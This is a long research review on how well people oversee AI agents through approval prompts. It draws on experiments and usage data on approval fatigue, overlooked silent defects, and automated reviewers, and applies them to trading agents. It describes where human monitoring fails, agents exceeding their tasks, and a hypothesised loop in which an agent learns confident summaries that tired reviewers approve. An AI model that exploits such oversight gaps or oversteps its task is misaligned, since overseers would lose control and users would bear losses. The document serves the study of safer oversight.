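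Turan assumed the fatigue curve without measuring it in people, and says that the advantage of partial review follows from this assumption. If reliability fell by 0.002 per request instead of 0.02, the same calculation would favour sending any action with more than about a 3% chance of being dangerous to the reviewer. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks a person's accumulated workload when deciding which cases to hand over.

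There is some evidence that reviewers become less vigilant as they receive more requests, as these models assume. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medical alerts, cites a study of UK hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study collected data at only one point in time and relied partly on self-reports, and it can't be used to estimate how quickly vigilance declines in someone who approves an agent's actions.

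Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable. Even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught on average. The absolute numbers in the table are therefore less informative than the general point that a request can use up more attention than it is worth.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree about which actions are risky, using three AI personas (cautious, pragmatic and focused on compliance) in place of human reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Both *d* and *f* assume that each action has a correct label. An order with an extra zero has a correct label because the customer asked for a different amount, but a speculative purchase that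 one customer would welcome and another would regret may not have one.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of industrial plants and aircraft who supervise automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator gets little practice at the job but has to do it well in an emergency, when it is hardest.

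If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions. Bainbridge calls monitoring them "an impossible task". She also cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

An approval prompt at least requires a response. But Bainbridge points out that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This is a reason to doubt ESMA's suggestion that traders retype an order's details to override a soft block, since a trader could copy an extra zero along with everything else.

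Reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that there was no target, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items didn't reliably change. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. Reading an order ticket is also a different task from searching an image, so the result may not carry over.

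If the effect carries over, *d* depends on *p*. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets became rare. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the reviewer would miss 30 to 40 of them rather than 10. A more reliable agent would still cause fewer losses, but part of the improvement would disappear because the reviewer had come to expect good orders.

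Bainbridge's irony applies best when the machine is better at the task than its supervisor. A customer can spot an order for the wrong fund without being a better trader than the agent, because the customer knows which fund they wanted. A customer asked to judge whether an agent's options strategy is sound is much closer to Bainbridge's operator, who has been given an impossible task.

### Oversight as a false assurance

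In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues more broadly against relying on human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to detain a defendant. Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some stress human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence doesn't show any of these approaches to be a reliable protection.

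People defer to wrong recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the outcome worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. In the terms used above, such reviewers raise *f* without improving *d* much. Explanations can increase people's trust in bad advice. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

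Green's other objection would hold even if reviewers were good at the job. He argues that promising human oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors to the person using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put an unreliable system into use.

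The evidence is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) describe the research as mixed and cite cases where operators caught automated errors. Green also cites an evaluation where Pennsylvania child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. Most of his examples involve predictions about people, where the reviewer has no original instruction to compare with the output. The argument about blame applies more directly to agents in markets, since brokers' terms already make customers responsible for their agents' orders.

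Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it, with experiments showing that people can oversee it, and then to submit that justification for public approval. A broker that followed the first requirement would measure its customers' *d* and *f* before relying on their clicks.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who delegates a task stops practising it and loses some of the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. Frequent, mostly routine requests also encourage quick judgements based on cues such as fluent writing, yet the user still has to notice the rare request that needs careful thought.

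These models also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve, which would make the agent harder to review.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and do not report a new experiment. They draw on research about automation, chatbots and programmers, and on users' own accounts, so their case is stronger for inattention than for a lasting loss of skill among people who approve agents' actions. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for a person to evaluate, whereas agents ask people to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is plausible, but measuring how much skill reviewers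 lose would require a study that followed the same people over months.

### Making the reviewer's job easier

None of these arguments rules out a better-designed reviewing job, for example one that shows reviewers more useful information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

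Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. One group saw a short description of the action. Another saw the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a statement of its consequences linked to the earlier steps.

| | Short description | Instruction and linked consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*d*) | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| False refusals (*f*) | 8.3% | 14.2% |
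| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the additional information. A plain chronological log with the same facts raised detection to 67.5%, and the further gain from linking those facts was statistically uncertain. For the customer with the $2,000 order, this suggests putting the original request for $200 beside the order ticket.

At these rates, if one action in a hundred is harmful, the better interface would stop about 31 more harmful actions out of every 10,000 actions, but would also wrongly refuse about 580 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Both rates might also fall when harmful requests are much rarer than in the experiment. Reviewing an automation that generated 390 requests in a trading day would take about 3.6 hours, up from 1.8.

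Firms could also rotate reviewers and enforce breaks, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. In Turan's model this works perfectly, since five reviewers could each check 25 of the 125 actions without tiring. But if fresh reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions, rotation won't raise that share. Rotation is also impractical for someone with a single brokerage account, as is Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to separate the reviewer from the person who benefits from the action.

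Planted test errors could keep reviewers alert and, unlike an approval rate, provide a direct estimate of *d*. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto scans of passengers' bags. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), planted targets with feedback raised the detection of rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. But in another, detection didn't improve for a type of target that never appeared among the planted ones. If a broker planted only orders with extra zeros, customers might get no better at spotting orders for the wrong fund.

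Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Planted errors also add work. Becker and colleagues used 50 for every 150 real displays, an increase of a third.

The remaining option is to ask the reviewer for fewer, more important decisions. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Suppose an automated filter flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. From 10,000 actions with 100 harmful ones, it sends the reviewer 179, of which 80 are harmful. The reviewer has less to read and, because nearly half of the requests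 are harmful, more reason to expect problems. If the reviewer catches 90% of those 80 harmful actions, the filter and reviewer together catch 72% of the original 100.

The reviewer can't catch the 20 harmful actions that the filter misses, because no person ever sees them. Those actions still need a hard limit on how much they can cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers when harmful actions are very rare. If only ten of the 10,000 actions were harmful, instead of 100, the same filter would send the reviewer 108 requests, only eight of them harmful.

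People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily pay closer attention to each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules for what an agent could do and saw prompts only for actions that their rules referred to them. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions in those prompts, compared with 40.3% among participants who used ordinary approval. The rules determined which actions led to prompts, so the comparison can't show that writing rules made people less careful.

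## Experiments on people who approve an agent's actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an AI agent and decided whether to approve its actions. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

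The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
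| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Here, adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have given a firm almost no extra protection. Together the two would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, but would have blocked about 16 if they had done as well on those as they did overall.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed about the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random.

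Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even when they had seen few prompts. Based on a model of a tiring reviewer, Turan recommends sending people fewer requests, but in this experiment that would at best have brought the detection rate back to about 17%.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study. A bad command couldn't have harmed their own files, and refusing it might have slowed a job they were paid to finish. People may look harder when they have something to lose, which would make the figure too low. They may also look harder when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make it too high. The experiment can't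 show which effect is larger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it is also unclear whether about one tester in seven reliably blocks such commands or every tester blocks about one in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully could help a firm only in the first case. The design also can't show whether people become more careful after learning that they approved something dangerous.

Neither detection rate is reported with a rate of false refusals. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so the 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless commands the software would also have blocked.

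The choice of commands probably favoured the software. Anthropic built auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, which presumably covers clearly dangerous commands. An order for the wrong fund doesn't fit that description, although auto mode also tries to check that actions match the user's request.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result too. It published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default, and the same article reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large for modest design choices to have reversed it, but they could easily have changed its size.

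Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has repeatedly warned about attacks on coding agents, accepts that asking people to approve actions constantly won't keep an agent safe. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in the content an agent reads. He is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is closer to setting a trading limit than to improving the review of each action.

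Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The advice seems to assume that people review much better when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment didn't test.

### Rules in advance or decisions case by case

If people pay little attention to each prompt, they could instead decide once, in advance, which kinds of action to allow. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this on 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Yan preregistered the study, publicly committing to the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

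Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and follow-up tasks. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. There were three groups:

- One group approved or refused every action.
- The second group had help from an AI model, which had sorted the actions beforehand. It allowed eight of them and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task.
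- The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Case by case | Sorted by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
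| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences among the actions, the people with rules set in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all of the required actions through, with the case-by-case group refusing about 6%, so there was no trade-off between protection and usefulness.

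Participants mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Together, the 35 participants with rules faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. If they had refused those 199 at the same rate as the case-by-case group, the rules group would have blocked about 61% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the case-by-case group did.

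The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so not seen those prompts, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If all 31 actions blocked by "never" rules had instead led to prompts, and people had refused every one, the rules group would still have approved 58% of its prompts for overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. Perhaps people who have set rules feel protected and relax. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

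The few rules that decided anything worked reasonably well. They blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they decided (67%), although "never" rules also blocked 11 required actions. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked both overreaching actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

Brokers' limits avoid this problem because somebody has to choose a number and can't choose "ask me each time" instead. Yan's categories also had no amounts or purposes, so a participant who wanted to allow the requested ride to the airport but not the lounge pass had to choose "ask". The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary users avoid broad rules, but much weaker evidence about specific limits that someone else has to set.

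The second group's results show no sign that a filter makes reviewers more alert. The previous section suggested that it might, because a larger share of the requests that reach them would be harmful. Seven of the second group's ten prompts were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18 in the case-by-case group, but the second group blocked slightly less of the overreach. That difference may well be due to chance.

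Two of the overreaching actions were purchases that the tasks didn't call for. In the case-by-case group, 32% of participants approved the lounge pass and 35% approved a $12 travel insurance policy. Among participants with rules who saw the prompts, 61% approved each purchase. But people may want things they didn't request. Some participants may have decided that the insurance was worth $12, and 88% of the case-by-case group approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, which is a stricter test than whether they prevented harm.

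The money was also imaginary, and the average session lasted about 11 minutes. Some participants in the rules group joined later and were not randomly assigned. Among participants recruited before then, the gap between the rules group and the case-by-case approval group was 25 points, though only 16 of them were in the rules group.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that people can do better when they supervise an agent than when they work alone. They built 16 imitation websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing another eight. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it play, or disagree by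 skipping the rest. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

According to the paper's text, supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the paper's table shows this in only ten. Supervision did worse in two tasks, and in the remaining four everyone avoided the manipulation either way. Averaged across the tasks, people avoided it 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising.

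Some of that improvement came from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself. In the other five tasks it stopped to ask the user. If the recordings followed the same pattern, these five tasks tell us the most about human approval:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
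| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, supervision raised the avoidance rate in these tasks from 33% to 54%. Each row's percentages come from only about a dozen people, so they are uncertain, but the overall direction is encouraging. A well-timed pause seems to make people notice things they would otherwise have clicked past.

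Supervisors often avoided a manipulation by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Abandoning the task for that reason on an honest website would be a false refusal. Every site in the study was manipulative, so Tang and colleagues couldn't measure how often participants would abandon a harmless purchase.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulations elsewhere on the page. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the site and said they would have picked different ones. An investor could similarly check every detail of an order for one fund without noticing a cheaper, equivalent fund.

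Participants almost always examined the details when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. They were willing to let an agent search for information or fill in forms, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves. This is some reason to expect people to take more care with payments than with routine steps, although participants were not spending their own money.

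### Checking work that looks finished

An agent can make an important mistake, such as choosing tickets for the wrong day, long before it asks for approval. The reviewer then has to find it in a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, a browser agent whose users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

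In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. Even with all these controls, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

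The one person with a wrong pizza order had read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. An approval screen based on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake, so Hossain and colleagues' interface takes the details of an action from a separate record of what the agent did.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still carry out a step badly, and a flowchart shows the process more clearly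 than how well the agent carried it out.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the agent's full log alone with a display that combined the log and the checklist. Each of 12 new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the log alone to 77.1% with the combined display, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the log alone and none with the new display. That small gain therefore came from fewer wrong rejections, not from catching more errors. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the log alone. Participants who caught an error took about 3 minutes 50 seconds with the new display,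 down from 4 minutes 31 seconds.

The best display that Hossain and colleagues tested raised detection, but mostly by adding facts that the short description left out. In the third Magentic-UI study, both displays already contained the task and the full log.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers more time and better tools. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read, run and edit the agent's code before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that those tests didn't reveal in the other two. The instructions included a warning that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

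Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to write code that totalled a member's charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal anything. The 71 cases thinned out at each stage of this kind of checking:

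- In 65 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required tests.
- In 40, they checked a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, their checks produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they fixed it. Participants fixed the other two by more general checks or by reading the code.

A manager who saw only the records of these sessions would find that almost everyone had checked the agent's work. This is a problem for any firm that wants to use review time or the number of checks as evidence of oversight. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent longer on the task than those who did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that extra time presumably went into the repair.

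A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect holds up, a broker that planted errors to keep its customers alert would have to plant them often.

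The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second. Practice could also explain some of this improvement.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the result from each study that is closest to ordinary review. The figures for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are again worked back from their averages.

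| Study | Cases with an error | Errors caught or avoided | Harmless cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | Four of six tasks, two of them silent | 39% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 45% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, log alone | Half | 54% | 8% |
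| Yan, case by case | Seven of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues, supervising | All | 85% | Not measured |

The detection rate was lowest in the study with the rarest errors and highest in the study where every case contained an error. Research on rare targets in visual search would predict this pattern. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none varied the frequency of errors alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies do so.

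An agent that people use probably oversteps at a rate closer to that in Anthropic's setting than in the others, because most customers would stop using an assistant that overstepped in seven of every 18 actions. Some of Anthropic's testers also saw more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one, while nobody in the other studies made more than 18 decisions.

People also catch errors more often when the errors are easier to see. In Tang and colleagues' study, all of the supervisors avoided the trap in which a website slipped an extra item into the cart, which they could see by comparing the cart with the task. Only a third dealt with information that the website had disguised. In the programming study, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. With Hossain and colleagues' best display, reviewers approved 18% of the requests that could be recognised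 as harmful on their own, and 28% of those that could be recognised as harmful only in light of earlier steps.

But showing people a danger isn't enough if they aren't paying attention. Testers approved 86% of Anthropic's planted commands, even though Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason. Someone who gets an unexpected email may ask whether it is safe, but someone who has delegated a task mainly wants to know whether it is done, so a permission prompt becomes an obstacle.

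Expertise in the task seems to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that the ten trades Interactive Brokers requires before a client can use autonomous trading teach the client much about spotting bad trades. A client who understands the product being traded is probably a better reviewer than one who has only approved many trades.

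Review time also differed greatly between the studies. Yan's case-by-case group spent about eight seconds on each action, while the programmers spent several minutes on each task. Few people would spend several minutes checking a $200 order, so the detection rate from a careful review is a poor guide to how often customers will catch problems.

### From code to orders and payments

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people catch errors in trades that an AI agent proposes. The closest work, *AllPath* (2026), describes one person's trading agent, which has run in an account with simulated money since August 2026. The agent could revise its own trading rules, at first only with the operator's approval and later without it.

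The operator vetoed two proposed revisions that had passed every automated check, and later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own. This suggests that a person who understands a strategy can catch problems that automated checks miss. But someone who runs an experimental agent and reviews changes to its rules has more reason to read carefully than a customer approving another routine order. One operator's decisions also can't show what share of errors people catch, because nobody planted errors or knows how many the operator missed.

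Orders should be easier to review than code in some ways. A ticket has only a few fields, and the customer doesn't need to know a programming language to read it. In the experiments, people did relatively well when they could compare a purchase with a simple request. Eight of the nine pizza orders ended up right, and 70% of Tang and colleagues' participants avoided the extra item in the cart even without an agent.

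Other features make orders harder to review. A dangerous command often looks dangerous because it deletes or uploads something. But a mistaken $2,000 order may differ from the intended $200 order by only a zero, and a payment to a fraudster's bank account looks like any other payment. These errors are more like the silent defects, most of which people missed despite several minutes of checking.

People also differ in how much they want an agent to do without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to act as shoppers whose agents were buying clothes or booking hotels. For each case, they chose whether the agent should leave the item, ask first or buy it automatically. "Ask first" was the most common answer, but people disagreed. A model trained on a few dozen of one person's choices could predict many of their other choices, but what it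 learned didn't transfer between clothes and hotels.

Someone who is happy for an agent to buy their shoes may want much tighter control over how it invests their money. Experiments with planted errors can't easily measure whether people refuse trades they would later regret.

The largest unknown is how stakes affect people's care, because none of the participants in these experiments could lose their own savings. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, make a similar criticism of controlled studies of AI oversight in general, which they say mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. People might be much more careful with a $5,000 payment of their own than with a command in someone else's test environment, but they might be no more careful with their hundredth $50 trade.

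For that reason, the coding results probably carry over best to frequent, small and mostly correct transactions. A broker would be unwise to assume that its customers catch exactly 13.6% of bad orders, and even more unwise to assume that they catch most of them. People may do considerably better when approving an occasional large payment, especially if they know the supplier and the screen shows what has changed since the last invoice.

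A broker could test fairly cheaply how well people catch an agent's bad orders. It could give volunteers an agent with a simulated account, have the agent propose accurate orders for several weeks, and then plant a few orders for the wrong fund or the wrong amount. The broker would need to count the good orders that people refused as well as the bad ones they approved, and to vary how often the errors appeared. Paying volunteers according to how the account performed would give them at least some money to lose.

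## Usage records, surveys and automated reviewers

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Unlike most participants in the experiments, these users had their own projects at stake.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively. But the better of the two reviewers compared earlier, who catches 90% of bad proposals and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones, would approve about the same share. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove reflexive approval either, because the same reviewer would reject 39% of plans if about 42% of them were bad. The share could be that high, since a plan can count as "bad" merely because the user prefers another approach. Rejecting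 a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes, because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

An earlier Anthropic article reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Users may have become less careful since then, the agent may now propose fewer bad commands, or the company may have measured the rate differently.

The 39% at least shows that people refuse an agent when they have a view on what it proposes. A broker might therefore learn more from asking a customer to approve a plan, such as selling a bond fund to buy three shares, than from asking about each order that follows. But the agent would have to keep to the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers often relied on an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. A broker could avoid this by automatically checking each order against the approved plan, much as ESMA wants firms to check child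 orders against their parent order.

### Switching the prompts off

The 97% figure excludes everyone who no longer sees prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

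Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic puts the share with this kind of rule at 43%, with another 5% allowing every shell command. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same "python" rule. A customer of a trading agent who got tired of approving small purchases and allowed purchases of any amount would be doing something similar.

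If people mostly write rules for routine commands, the prompts that remain should be riskier than average, which makes the 97% somewhat more worrying.

People also rely less on prompts as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. For users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

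Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so some of the increase in interruptions may only reflect that users who no longer do so have to interrupt instead. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). We can't learn much from either figure about how often people catch harmful actions.

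Interrupting an agent works reasonably well when it is writing code, which the user can usually restore. A model graded nearly a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public service for developers and rated only 0.8% of them irreversible. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous uses, scoring 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. By the time a user interrupts a trading agent, its last order may already have filled.

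### What practitioners say they check

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their attention, though respondents may overstate how careful they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| What respondents said they do | Share |
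|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who said they read the requests carefully, and even harder to reconcile with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked.

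Respondents said they looked harder when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and when a request was unexpected (63.6%). Familiarity made them less careful, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees also relaxed when the agent worked in a controlled environment. One described deciding "I'm not going to read anything" when facing a three-hour deadline.

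A customer who reacts to the same cues would probably look closely at a payment to an unfamiliar supplier, but not at the amount of an order for the fund they asked about, even if it had an extra zero.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could explain that difference. By analogy, a firm shouldn't assume that an accountant who reconciles the books carefully each month also reads each payment request.

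Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The result suggests that a fraud warning on a broker's website won't be enough to make customers read their approval requests, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

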